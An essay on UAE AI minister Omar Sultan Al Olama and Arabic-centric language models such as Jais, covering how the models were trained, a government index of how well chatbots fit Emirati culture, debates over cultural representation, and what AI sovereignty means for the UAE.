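# Omar Sultan Al Olama on Arabic-language AI models such as Jais

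## Al Olama's office and the making of Jais

Omar Sultan Al Olama has been the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for artificial intelligence since October 2017, when no other country had such a minister. He has since argued that Arabic speakers and smaller states need AI models that represent them and that they control. Jais, one Emirati attempt at this, is a family of large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions and write. It is Arabic-centric, meaning its developers prioritized Arabic in the training data and design but also included English. Jais is named after the country's highest mountain, and its first version came out in August 2023.

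Three organisations, not Al Olama, built Jais: Inception, a company in the Abu Dhabi technology group G42; the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate research university in the same city; and Cerebras Systems, a US maker of AI chips.

### The minister and the builders

Al Olama's portfolio expanded in July 2020 to include the digital economy and remote work, and in 2023 he also became director general of the Prime Minister's Office, according to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. His office makes policy, and a second official biography, the World Economic Forum's *Omar Sultan Al Olama*, does not list training a language model as part of its work. The biography credits him with driving the national AI strategy and lists attracting and training people for AI jobs, promoting joint research with selected industries, regulation, and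 supplying data and infrastructure. Its examples include a personal data protection law and a National Program for Coders. The stated aim is to double the digital economy's contribution to non-oil GDP within a decade.

Many of his other posts are in Dubai, including senior roles at the Dubai Future Foundation and the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy. Jais comes from Abu Dhabi, a different emirate with its own institutions.

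The only formal tie these biographies show between Al Olama and the makers of Jais is his seat on MBZUAI's Advisory Board. The board meets once a year, makes recommendations and acts as an ambassador for the university, according to MBZUAI's *Leadership and governance*. It is separate from the Board of Trustees. MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* lists Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, as a trustee but does not list Al Olama.

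MBZUAI's launch announcement, *Meet “Jais”, The World’s Most Advanced Arabic Large Language Model* (2023), does not mention Al Olama's office. It names the three developers, six academic partners and seven organisations that would be the first to use the model, including the federal ministries of foreign affairs and industry. Al Olama may have encouraged the project informally, but it would be a mistake to attribute the developers' statements about Jais to him.

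### Why Arabic is hard for language models

The developers complained that the leading models had learned mainly from English. In *Jais and Jais-chat*, the paper that accompanied the first release, Sahu, Jia and colleagues (2023) put the number of Arabic speakers above 400 million and described how little Arabic text there was to train on. Developers count training text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. English collections of up to two trillion tokens were readily available in 2023. The Jais team's Arabic collection, which they called the largest to date, had 72 billion, and they had to translate English text to reach that total. Arabic Wikipedia supplied only 174 million tokens, while the translated English Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion.

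Arabic also attaches conjunctions and pronouns to the noun or verb, so "and his house" is a single word. A noun therefore appears in many written forms, and a model has fewer examples of each to learn from. Software that splits text into tokens makes this worse if its designers tuned it to English. In the Jais team's test, the splitter of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, used an average of 4.17 tokens per Arabic word and 1.10 per English word. An Arabic sentence split this way takes about four times as much computation as it would at the English rate, and fills about four times as much of the model's limited working space.

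Writers of everyday Arabic leave out the short vowels. The three letters k-t-b can stand for *kataba* (he wrote), *kutiba* (it was written) or *kutub* (books), and both readers and models have to work out which from the rest of the sentence. Marks above and below the letters can show the vowels, but few texts outside scripture, poetry and schoolbooks include them.

Arabic speakers also use dialects that differ from Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language that Arab countries share. The Jais Team's *Jais 2* (2026) includes an example conversation in which "How are you?", said to a man, is *kayfa haluka* in the standard language, *izzayak* in Egypt, *shlonak* in the Gulf and *kif dayir* in Morocco. Many people also type dialect in Latin letters, known as Arabizi. News archives, books and United Nations transcripts are easy to collect, but they are overwhelmingly in the standard language.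 Even when developers add dialect text, one system has to handle Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi speech alongside the standard language without getting worse at any of them, as Khaleej Times' *Why teaching Arabic to AI is hard* explains in connection with Falcon-H1 Arabic, a rival model from Abu Dhabi.

### How the developers trained the first Jais

The first Jais had 13 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Nearly half of the Arabic text its makers initially gathered, 25 billion tokens, came from the Arabic part of C4, a cleaned copy of a public web crawl. Another 22 billion came from a collection that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence compiled. News archives, about 6,500 Arabic books and smaller sets made up most of the rest.

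This gave 55 billion tokens. The team then used its own system to translate English Wikipedia and a large set of English books, which added 18 billion tokens and brought the total to 72 billion after rounding. About a quarter of the Arabic in Jais is therefore translated from English. The share may be slightly higher, because the paper's itemised list includes the translated Wikipedia in the 55 billion.

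The team then filtered out documents that were very short or very long or contained too little Arabic, and stripped web code and boilerplate such as the names of news channels. Finally, it removed near-duplicates. It filtered Arabic text less strictly than English because it had less Arabic to spare.

They also built their own splitter, training it on equal amounts of Arabic and English. It starts from small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent pairs until its vocabulary has 84,992 entries. It used an average of 1.05 tokens per Arabic word.

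Training itself is a long exercise in prediction. The model takes a run of 2,048 tokens and, at each position, gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that actually came next and N is the number of predictions. A prediction adds almost nothing to L if the model gave xₜ a probability near 1, and it adds more the lower that probability was. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers L.

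The announcement advertised 116 billion Arabic tokens, a figure that includes repeated text. The team had 72 billion Arabic tokens and trained on them 1.6 times on average, which gives about 116 billion, allowing for rounding. It also trained once on 232 billion tokens of English and 46 billion of computer code. The announcement calls that second portion "279 billion English" tokens, but the model card, Inception42's *Jais-13b*, correctly labels it as English and code. Arabic makes up 29% of the 395 billion total. Sahu and colleagues also give a figure of 33%, which holds only if one leaves out the code.

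The batch size helps check the total. The card lists 1,920 sequences per step, and 1,920 × 2,048 tokens × 100,551 steps is 395 billion tokens. The paper lists 3,392 sequences, which would make nearly 700 billion, so the card's figure is probably right.

The team put so much English into Jais because they had too little Arabic text for a model of its size. The Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used rule of thumb, calls for around twenty training tokens per parameter, or some 260 billion for a 13-billion-parameter model. The team thought Arabic might need as few as 14 per parameter, but that still means 182 billion, and they had only 72 billion. They could train a smaller model, or add text in another language and hope that what the model learned from it would carry over to Arabic.

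They tested the second option before committing to it. They kept the Arabic text fixed, trained models of 590 million to 30 billion parameters with different amounts of English, and measured the loss on Arabic text kept out of training. Adding English hurt the models with 590 million and 1.3 billion parameters but helped those with 6.7 billion and 13 billion. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on two parts English to one part Arabic beat a 30-billion-parameter Arabic-only model "by a sizable margin". Sahu and colleagues took this to mean that larger models have room to share what they learn between languages. They did not test every size at every ratio, and they cautioned that performance had fallen in earlier work with ten times as much English. Still, the result is quite strong evidence that a purely Arabic model trained on the data available in 2023 would have been worse at Arabic.

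Jais was trained on 16 Cerebras machines inside Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer that Cerebras built with G42. A central store held the model's parameters and sent each layer to every machine. Each machine processed its own share of the text, and the network linking the machines added up their corrections before the store updated the parameters.

The resulting model could continue a text but not hold a conversation. For the chat version, the team trained it further on about 10 million pairs of prompts and answers, 3.7 million of them in Arabic. According to the paper's list, about 60% of the Arabic pairs were translated from English. The team wrote or compiled its own questions about the UAE and the surrounding region, which made up 15,018 Arabic pairs, or 0.4% of the Arabic total. It used a further set to train the model to decline unsafe requests politely.

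Inception released both versions with open weights, so that anyone could download, run and retrain them.

### From 30 billion parameters to Jais 3

A 30-billion-parameter model followed, and then a batch of 20 models in 2024. G42 had earlier folded Inception into another of its companies, Core42, and Middle East AI News' *G42 relaunches Inception with family of 20 open-source Jais AI models* reports the release as part of Inception's return as a separate business. The batch consisted of ten models and a chat version of each. The developers trained seven of the ten, the largest with 30 billion parameters, using the 2023 method with more text. For the other three, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, they adapted Llama 2, a family of models that the US company Meta had already trained, to Arabic.

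Inception's *Jais Family Model Card* describes how the developers adapted Llama 2 to Arabic. Llama 2's vocabulary handled Arabic badly, so they added 32,000 Arabic tokens from the 30-billion-parameter Jais, which cut the number of tokens per Arabic word by more than two-thirds. Each new token needed an embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent it. The two models shared many English tokens, so the developers used those tokens' embeddings to work out a linear map from Jais's embeddings to Llama 2's, then applied it to Jais's Arabic embeddings. They trained only the embeddings for about the first 15 billion tokens, then trained the whole model.

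| Model | Release | Starting point | Arabic tokens | All tokens | Arabic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 13B | August 2023 | From scratch | 116 billion | 395 billion | 29% |
| Jais 30B, long-context version | 2024 | From scratch | 490 billion | 1,666 billion | 29% |
| Jais adapted 70B | 2024 | Llama 2 | 334 billion | 371 billion | 90% |
| Jais 2 70B | December 2025 | From scratch | Over 600 billion | About 2,200 billion | About 27% |

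The 90% in the third row is a little misleading because it covers only the training that Inception and Cerebras added. Meta had already trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, and including those lowers the Arabic share to about 14%. For the whole 2024 family, the card lists only Modern Standard Arabic and English, not the dialects.

With Jais 2, the three original partners returned to training from scratch. They released it on 9 December 2025 in two sizes, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (MBZUAI, 2025). Its training data included more than 600 billion Arabic tokens, but Arabic text was still in short supply. At twenty tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 30 billion parameters, less than half the size of the larger Jais 2. Another 1.6 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code made up the difference.

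The bigger change came after the main training. The 2023 model learned most of what it knew about Arab life from web pages and news, plus those 15,018 questions. For Jais 2, the developers chose particular parts of the culture to teach directly. They prepared Arabic instruction data covering 17 dialects and Arabizi, along with separate sets on poetry, Islamic questions, cooking and dream interpretation.

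Jais 3 arrived in October 2026. Arafa (2026), in *Talking your language*, credits it to MBZUAI and Inception42, the name under which the first Jais models now also appear on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The fullest account is Emarat Al Youm's *«جيس 3».. منظومة ذكاء اصطناعي للكلام والكتابة والوكلاء بـ «العربية»* (2026), which describes six open language models, with 900 million to 375 billion parameters, and a separate speech model. The speech model transcribes standard Arabic and the dialects of 19 Arab countries. It handles speech that switches into English or French partway through, writing each word in its own alphabet, and can restore missing vowel marks.

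All of the Jais 3 models start from K2 Horizon, a general-purpose family that MBZUAI had released a month earlier. The developers have returned to adapting an existing model, as they did with Llama 2, but this one comes from Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI (2026) released K2 Horizon openly, publishing its code, training data and methods as well as its weights.

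## Representation: should AI reflect a country's language and culture?

The makers of Jais built it to be good at Arabic, but Al Olama's public argument starts from a worry about what foreign chatbots tell people about the UAE. On 4 November 2025, during the government's annual meetings in Abu Dhabi, he announced a test of how well these systems fit the country's culture. As Al Qaydi reported in *UAE launches 'AI in the ring'* (2025), he said that "every person in the future will ask these systems questions about our history" and about the country's traditions. He added that the UAE had to find out how the systems see the country and whether they fit its culture.

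### The argument, step by step

Al Olama left most of the steps unstated. The version below is a reconstruction, and the wording is not his:

1. People will ask AI systems about the UAE's history, traditions and way of life.
2. The answers will contain some picture of the country, which may be wrong or may clash with its culture.
3. People will believe much of what they read.
4. The government has a duty to look after the national culture.
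5. The government therefore has to find out what picture the systems give.

The conclusion is modest, since it commits the UAE only to measuring something. By the end of the month Al Olama went further, saying that AI systems in the country should "reinforce national identity rather than dilute it", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gemini Named Most Culturally Aligned AI in UAE’s First-of-its-Kind Index*. The five steps support this stronger conclusion only if the government is also entitled to decide which picture of the country is right. Neither conclusion requires the UAE to build its own model.

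People probably will put such questions to AI. According to Al Qaydi, a Microsoft report put AI use in the UAE at 58% of the population, the highest rate in the world. Al Olama's office adds that 48% of Generation Z rely on AI as their primary source of information, but its press release, UAE AI Office's *UAE announces Google Gemini Is Now the Most Culturally Accurate AI* (2025), doesn't cite a survey or specify a country for that figure. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East applies the figure to the UAE but makes the weaker claim that AI is "a primary source".

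There is decent evidence that the answers reflect an outsider's view. In *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025), a position paper that argues from existing work, Amr Keleg, a language-technology researcher at the University of Edinburgh, cites six studies in which models' answers suited Western users better than others. One likely cause is that developers rarely ask Arabs what they want. Keleg's example is PRISM, a collection of people's preferences about chatbot answers. Of its 1,500 participants, 51 lived in the Middle East, 47 of them in Israel. Only 14 described themselves as Middle Eastern or Arab.

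The weakest step in the argument is the claim that chatbots change what Emiratis think of their own country. Neither Al Olama nor his office has offered evidence for this, and people who grew up with a custom are probably harder to mislead about it than foreigners or young children.

Al Olama's remarks are about Emirati history, traditions and identity, and he does not appear to have made a public case for Arabic as a language. The closest he comes is saying, in a paraphrase by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, that models must handle local dialects precisely. Others do make that case. MBZUAI described Arabic as the cornerstone of its speakers' identity in *AI and the Arabic language* (2024). The Abu Dhabi newspaper The National complained in an editorial, *It's time to teach AI that humanity does not speak with one* (2026), that English and western cultural assumptions filter much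 of the information through which people understand the world. Kareem Darwish, who works on Qatar's Arabic model Fanar, argues in *Why We Need Arabic Language Models* (2025) that models trained mostly on English and other Western languages tend to reflect the assumptions and values found in that data.

### Four meanings of representation

People who want AI to "represent" Arabs or Emiratis may want any of four things, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. The illustrative questions below do not come from Al Olama's test.

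| Meaning | Example question | Who can mark the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency in Arabic | "Summarise this court ruling in Modern Standard Arabic." | Any well-educated reader of Arabic |
| Command of a dialect | "How would an Emirati grandmother ask a boy why he is late?" | Speakers of that dialect |
| Knowledge of customs and history | "What is Al Ayyala, and when do Emiratis perform it?" | People who know the custom, with records to check them against |
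| Agreement with values a state endorses | "Should a man turn down a job abroad to stay near his parents?" | Whoever the state appoints |

On ArabCulture-Dialogue, an MBZUAI benchmark that covers standard Arabic and 13 national dialects, AI models did much better on cultural knowledge than on writing in dialect. Leading global models picked the culturally appropriate reply around 95 per cent of the time but succeeded at writing in dialect only about half the time, and Emirati was among the hardest dialects, according to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI builds first cultural benchmark for Arabic AI*. The Emirati state news agency also led with this gap, in a story Emarat Al Youm ran as *من الإمارات.. أول معيار لاختبار فهم الذكاء الاصطناعي لـ 13 لهجة عربية* (2026). Part of the gap may come from the test format, because recognising a good reply is easier than writing one.

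Scholars of the Gulf are less impressed by how models handle customs. *AI is struggling to hear the Gulf’s music* (Guedes, 2026) includes among its examples Al Ayyala, the Emirati performing art in the third row of the table, which AI systems struggle to recognise. Elsir Ali Saad of Umm Al Quwain University says models give a stiff dictionary definition of *al-sana'*, the Emirati code of good manners, and miss the values behind it. He says they can also analyse a line of Nabati poetry, the vernacular verse of the Gulf, without grasping its history or feeling. He blames the training material, since Emiratis passed on most of their heritage by word of mouth before anyone wrote it down. These are opinions from a newspaper feature, Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي والثقافة الإماراتية.. هل تدرك «الخوارزميات» خصوصية المفردة المحلية ؟* (2026), and he gives no test results there. They are still compatible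 with the mid-90s scores, because a model may choose the polite reply from a list but fail to produce it unprompted.

Fluent Arabic can also hide a poor cultural fit in the tests used to evaluate models. In *Towards Inclusive Arabic LLMs*, Nacar, Sibaee and colleagues (2025) examined the Arabic version of MMLU, a large set of exam questions first written in English. Eleven experts reviewed more than 2,500 of the questions, rating fluency and adequacy separately from cultural appropriateness, bias, religious sensitivity and respect for social norms. They found significant misalignment, particularly on religion and morality. A developer who tunes a model to score well on such questions may therefore be teaching it Western assumptions in good Arabic. In response, Nacar and colleagues wrote guidelines for annotators and added culturally richer material to the benchmark.

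### The "AI in the Ring" index

Al Olama's test was originally meant to have 250 prompts about the UAE's history, culture and social norms. The final version, whose results his office announced on 28 November 2025, had more than 400 questions. The office put them to 11 models and collected 5,200 answers, or about 473 per model, which would fit some 470 questions asked once each.

A committee of Emirati experts judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The office calls its method "human–AI red-teaming", which means deliberately trying to draw out mistakes, and it used a purpose-built platform to watch for bias and odd outputs. The full ranking appears in Arabian Business' *UAE ranks Google Gemini as top AI model for cultural intelligence*:

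| Rank | Model | Developer's country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States |
| 2 | GPT-4o | United States |
| 3 | o1 | United States |
| 4 | Cohere Command | Canada |
| 5 | Grok 4 | United States |
| 6 | DeepSeek | China |
| 7 | Qwen Max | China |
| 8 | Kimi K2 | China |
| 9 | Mistral Medium 3.1 | France |
| 10 | Llama 4 Maverick | United States |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | United States |

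Neither Jais nor its rival Falcon is on the list. The office reported testing 11 models and the list has 11 names, so it almost certainly tested neither. Trends MENA's *UAE’s AI Office announces Google Gemini as top model*, a longer version of the announcement, describes a comparison "between international models". This wording shows that the office chose the scope deliberately, but not why. Emirati readers might reasonably have wanted to know how the home-grown models compared.

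The questions covered seven dimensions: historical context, creative and poetic writing, Emirati Arabic and its dialects, cultural symbols, social behaviour, social and religious topics, and Emirati values and ethics. Most of these test knowledge of customs, one tests dialect, and the last tests agreement with values. No dimension is devoted to fluency in standard Arabic. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the judges marked answers for accuracy, nuance and alignment with national values. An accurate answer about an unflattering episode in the country's past could therefore score well for accuracy but badly for alignment with values, and a single overall ranking would not show the difference.

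Al Olama's office had promised to share the results transparently. Its release links to a full report, but neither the release nor the press coverage gives any scores, overall or by dimension. They also omit the questions, the language the office asked them in, the names and number of the judges, and how often the judges disagreed. Without scores, readers can't tell how large Gemini's lead was or whether its answers were good.

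The release's headline also misstated what the office had tested. It called Gemini the most culturally accurate AI "for Arabs", but the line beneath it described an assessment of alignment with "Emirati identity and values". The judges and topics were all Emirati, and Emiratis make up well under 1% of the world's Arabic speakers. Some newspapers repeated the mistake, including Middle East Online in *UAE announces Google Gemini is now most culturally accurate AI for Arabs* (2025).

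The government was already promoting the winner. In October 2025 it had announced a year of free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro for every university student in the country. Hiding the models' names from the judges was a sensible protection against favouritism, and there is no sign that the deal affected the result, but the office that chose the questions is part of the same government.

### Build a local model or correct the foreign ones?

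The index provides little evidence on this because it included no local model. The missing scores also matter. The cultural case for a separate Emirati model is weak if the judges thought nine in ten of Gemini's answers were good, but if they thought four in ten were, every leading foreign model falls short and a local one might do better.

Al Olama said he planned to correct the foreign models, using the results to help developers understand how their systems interpret the nation's values. That makes sense if the models mainly lack material to learn from. Mohamed Abdulzaher, who runs a research group on AI and journalism, suggests in Al Bayan that specialists record the vocabulary of the Emirati dialect in text, sound and pictures and feed it to a range of models. Once such a collection exists, Google can train on it as easily as the developers of Jais can.

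A local developer without that material has the same problem as a foreign one. Most of the Arabic examples used to train the first Jais to chat were translated from English, and very few concerned the UAE. Keleg notes that most Arabic models at the time were trained to respond using machine-translated or recycled data. He thinks it "could be an overclaim" to assume that such models represent Arab culture better by default, and he is right that their makers should have to prove it.

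The case for building models locally is stronger for dialect. Global models still fail about half the time when writing in dialect, and a foreign company has little commercial reason to perfect one with so few speakers. Gemini, GPT-4o, o1 and Grok 4 are also closed, so the UAE can only ask their owners to correct them. Anyone can retrain DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and the two Llama models, but these came sixth, eighth, tenth and eleventh of the 11 models in the index. A low rank may not mean weak Arabic, though. Llama 4 Maverick, which came tenth, was among the ten best models on a set of mostly exam-style Arabic tests in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025).

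By itself, the wish for representation justifies recording Emirati speech and customs and testing every developer's models on them, including Jais. It only modestly supports training a new model from scratch.

### Who decides what a culture's values are?

Witnesses or recordings can show when Emiratis perform Al Ayyala, but they can't settle in the same way whether a man should put his parents before his career. Emiratis themselves will disagree about that, depending on their age, family and temperament. Al Olama speaks of the country's "authentic values" as though everyone agreed on the list, but his office set up the test and a committee of experts decided what counted as a good answer. If the experts all came from similar backgrounds, the index may have measured the outlook of one part of Emirati society.

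The obvious defence is that somebody always decides which answers a model favours. A model trained mainly on English text already leans towards certain answers about family, religion and duty, and no Emirati had a say in them. A government at least has some responsibility to its citizens, which Google does not have. I would give this argument less weight where citizens cannot vote their rulers out, as in the UAE, because the state's idea of the national character can drift from the public's without anyone correcting it.

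The office could ease the worry by saying who the judges were, reporting where they disagreed, and scoring values separately from facts. Others would give AI a smaller role. In El Dostor's *حسين حمودة* (2026), the critic Hussein Hammouda warns against leaving the representation of Arabic and its culture entirely to AI.

### One Arab culture or many?

An objection that Keleg made months earlier applies to the "for Arabs" headline. He argues that Arabs do not share a single culture, yet people who build and test Arabic models often act as if they do. One of his examples comes from a set of multiple-choice questions that Arabic speakers had edited by hand. The question is about what a man should wear to a family gathering, and the answer marked correct is a jellabiya and ghutra, a long robe and headcloth. That is fine in parts of the Gulf but wrong in many other Arab countries, where a shirt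 and trousers, another of the options, would be the natural choice.

A second example comes from ACVA, a benchmark of more than 8,000 true-or-false statements about Arab culture. It labels the statement that men and women can sit together in cafes as false, though they do in many Arab cities. It also labels as true the statement that Arabs consider Islam an integral part of their identity, which overlooks the Christians of Egypt and Lebanon. Keleg points out that "most Arabs" would have been more accurate. One of OpenAI's GPT models generated the statements, so Arabic models scored higher when their answers matched an American model's description of Arabs.

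Keleg accepts that Arabs share many norms and values, but says that each region expresses them differently. He wants research teams from across the Arab world, and training data that reflects more than a few communities. He also wants developers to find out which topics people care about and which language they prefer for each, since many North Africans might choose French. Developers tend to assume that religion interests everyone, for instance, without asking whether people want a chatbot's help with it. He would have them check with users before making choices like the separate set of Islamic questions in Jais 2.

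This objection mostly does not apply to Al Olama's argument, because he talks about Emirati culture and his office used Emirati judges. Keleg cites research that supports that choice of judges. In it, Arabic speakers labelling text in a dialect they did not speak were harsher about hate speech and worse at spotting sarcasm. The objection applies more strongly to Jais, which its makers offer to Arabic speakers everywhere.

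Each country could have its own model. Egypt is working on a national one (El Dostor, 2026, *اللغة العربية في عصر الذكاء الاصطناعي.. كيف تبني مصر نموذجها الوطني؟*), and the Omani company Rihal has launched RAWA, an open-source model for the Omani dialect (Al Ansari, 2026, *Rihal launches Oman's first open-source AI model for Omani dialect*). But Arabic text is scarce even across the whole Arab world, and a country that relied on its own writing would have far less.

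A better reply to Keleg is for Arab countries to share one large model, which is the expensive part, and adapt it locally. They have the standard language and many norms in common, which the model can learn from pooled text. Each country can then add its own dialect and customs, and have its own people judge the answers. Open weights make this possible, and the 17 dialects in Jais 2's instruction data are a step towards it. This would not settle disagreements among Egyptians, or among Emiratis, about what their values are.

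## Sovereignty: what Al Olama means by it and how far Jais provides it

A country that adapts a shared model still depends on whoever made it. Al Olama's statements about this dependence predate his cultural test, and his first position was modest. In September 2023, shortly after the first Jais came out, Time magazine put him on its list of influential people in AI. "We cannot compete with China and the US," he said in an interview quoted in The National's *Omar Al Olama named on Time list of 100 most influential people*, and he doubted that the UAE would ever want to. He thought the country should "complement the big players" by making rules quickly, letting companies try out AI under them, and exporting what it learned.

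The same month, he told Axios that the UAE wanted to provide solutions for countries "not able to develop AI solutions internally" (*UAE wants to disrupt the AI superpowers*). Axios saw this as competition with China's Digital Silk Road, a programme of digital projects abroad. It added that the plan might leave the UAE freer to differ from US foreign policy.

### From national models to "sovereign options"

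In February 2024 Al Olama interviewed Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the US chipmaker Nvidia, on stage at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Huang said every country should own the production of its own intelligence, because national AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Al Olama replied, "We completely subscribe to that vision", and gave it as the reason the UAE was "moving aggressively on creating large language models and mobilizing compute". This account is from Nvidia's own blog (Caulfield, in *NVIDIA CEO*). The exchange links Al Olama's two themes, culture and control, but the words about culture are Huang's.

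Al Olama may not have changed his mind, since a country can build a model for its own use without hoping to beat OpenAI. But owning the means of producing AI is more ambitious than complementing the countries that already own them.

That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. In a POLITICO Tech interview days later, which the Atlantic Council hosted and wrote up, Al Olama compared the deal to a marriage. He said a company with the US government's backing would not have invested without reassurance that the two sides shared "moral, strategic grounds", but he did not accept that this meant siding with Washington against Beijing. By June he was blunter, saying in an interview that Al-Monitor (2024) carried that the UAE had to be "selective of who we work with". He said it would discuss with the US which dealings with other countries Washington was comfortable with, and he expected "complete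 alignment" on AI. So a few months after endorsing national ownership of AI, he accepted that another government would have a say in the UAE's choice of partners.

Al Olama made his fullest statement on sovereignty in January 2026, at the Machines Can Think summit in Abu Dhabi. He predicted that the market would consolidate until there were "a few predominant models in the world". He said countries unable to build one should have an option that "does not look for profit", which they could "build on top of" and "train and fine-tune", and that the UAE wanted to be their partner. Cabral, in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, names Jais as an example of the UAE's success with language models, but the sentence is the reporter's, not a quotation from Al Olama.

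He made a similar argument at the United Nations in July, when he called for prioritizing access to technology and infrastructure (Combs (2026), in *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*). In these later statements, a country is sovereign if it can change a model and choose whom to work with, even if it did not build the model itself.

### Four layers of control

Others in Abu Dhabi use the word differently. Richard Morton, managing director of MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models, uses "100% sovereign" for a model that Emiratis control from its base to its final training. In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi treats sovereignty as a practical matter of data control, deployment and trust. He proposes "digital embassies", legal and technical safeguards that would let a country use computers abroad without giving up its sovereignty. In Huang's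 version, by contrast, the country owns the production.

Measurements of sovereignty also depend on how it is defined. Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, scores national models on government-led ownership, whether the country built the base model, depth in the local language, and mass use. Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index* (2026) reports that Jais 2 is among the leaders. The criteria don't cover chips, which helps the Gulf states considerably.

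It is clearer to split control into layers. The scheme below is not Al Olama's.

| Layer | A country has control if it can... | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Choose the training text and keep users' questions under its own law | A foreign company or court gets access to the questions |
| Model weights | Copy, run and retrain the model without asking | The owner changes the answers, raises the price or ends the service |
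| Computers and chips | Run today's model and train the next one | An export ban or a military strike stops the work |
| Freedom to switch | Replace a supplier at a bearable cost | The supplier dictates terms |

Jais does fairly well on data. Its developers hold their own copies of the training text, which nobody can withdraw. But much of the first model's Arabic came from a Beijing institute's collection or from translated English, so they had less control over what the text contained. A ministry that runs Jais on its own machines keeps its users' questions there, as it would with an American open-weight model, instead of sending them to the host of a chatbot.

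Jais gives a country a lot of control over the model's weights, because Inception cannot take them back once someone has downloaded them. This is also true of the version built on Llama 2, although Meta chose its original design and data.

MBZUAI evidently saw foreign base models as a problem. *MBZUAI to release first fully sovereign UAE AI model* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the university announced K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, as the UAE's first "fully sovereign" one. The university had trained K2 Think, its mathematics and reasoning model, on a foreign base, and Morton said it had now completely retrained K2 Think on K2-V2. It is unclear why K2-V2 counted as the first, since the developers of Jais had trained their own base model in 2023 and another in 2025. Perhaps those did not qualify because Cerebras, an American company, was involved.

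K2-V2 goes further in one respect, because the university publishes the model's data composition, training methods and intermediate versions along with the final weights. Another country with enough computers could learn from these how to make a successor, which it could not learn from the weights alone.

### Chips, and the limits of switching

The UAE has much less control over chips. The developers trained the first Jais on machines from Cerebras, and the country cannot buy the most advanced American chips without the US government's permission. The Middle East Institute says the UAE's technological future depends on access to these chips, which are subject to strict export controls that the US designed to slow China. In a speech around May 2026, published by the UAE Embassy in Washington, Ambassador Al Otaiba said the US had approved thousands of next-generation chips the previous November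 and that the first batch had arrived.

Those chips are for a data-centre campus that the UAE and the US are developing in Abu Dhabi. Its best-known part is Stargate UAE, which Al Olama called "the most famous piece of evidence" for international cooperation on AI infrastructure. He put its cost at more than $30 billion, 50% more than was forecast in spring 2025. Ibrahim explains that Stargate is a 1-gigawatt cluster inside a 5-gigawatt campus, with a first phase of 200 megawatts due in 2026. Cabral gives the project's capacity as 5 gigawatts, which is the figure for the whole campus. G42's data-centre company is building Stargate with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

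The buildings and power supply will be in the UAE, and American companies will be among the main users. Al Otaiba said that "American technology can serve roughly half the world's population" from Abu Dhabi. This gives the UAE some bargaining power, because companies that rely on Emirati land and electricity would also suffer if relations broke down, but Washington can still hold up the next shipment of chips.

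Keeping the computers in the UAE also brings physical risks. After the US and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran targeted the UAE offices and data centres of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, according to DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026). The blockade of the Strait of Hormuz also delayed hardware deliveries. Open weights offer some protection, because a copy of Jais in another country would survive the loss of the original data centre.

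A chip ban would hurt future models much more than existing ones. The smaller Jais 2 model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on one good graphics card. The larger one takes up 140 gigabytes and needs a small server. Jais 2 was trained on about 2,200 billion tokens, so a government that trained the same model further on one billion tokens of its own dialect would need roughly 1/2,200 of the original computing. A country with modest hardware could do that, but it could not train a rival to the leading models.

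Jais also leaves users considerable freedom to switch to another open model, and its developers have changed base models more than once. Their use of Cerebras shows that Nvidia is not the only possible supplier of chips, but both companies are American. The UAE can switch between American suppliers much more easily than it can leave them, because it has largely given up the Chinese alternative. According to a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, cited by DW, the country cut all AI ties with China in 2023. "All" may be too strong, since Al Olama was still talking in June 2024 about what Washington would accept.

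Its governments have not avoided American AI at home, either. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI covering government services and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). In Dubai, the AI Seal programme grades AI companies from D to S, partly by their local presence. Al Olama explained in Frontier Enterprise's *AI as national policy* that the S grade is for companies that have headquarters in the UAE or meet other criteria, and that a government agency must choose an S company over a C company if their pitches are similar. The rule favours local companies, but an Emirati company could presumably earn an S while selling a service built on someone else's model.

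### Would an Emirati model make another country sovereign?

Al Olama began his January argument by predicting that a few models will dominate. This is plausible for base models. Alibaba's open models passed 3 billion downloads in six months, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026). But if a few models do dominate, an Emirati model is less likely to be one of them. EnterpriseAM, summarising another Bloomberg report, says that Falcon, then the country's most competitive model, struggled to gain ground against Meta and DeepSeek. In 2023, Al Olama had said that the UAE could not compete with the US and China, where those companies are based.

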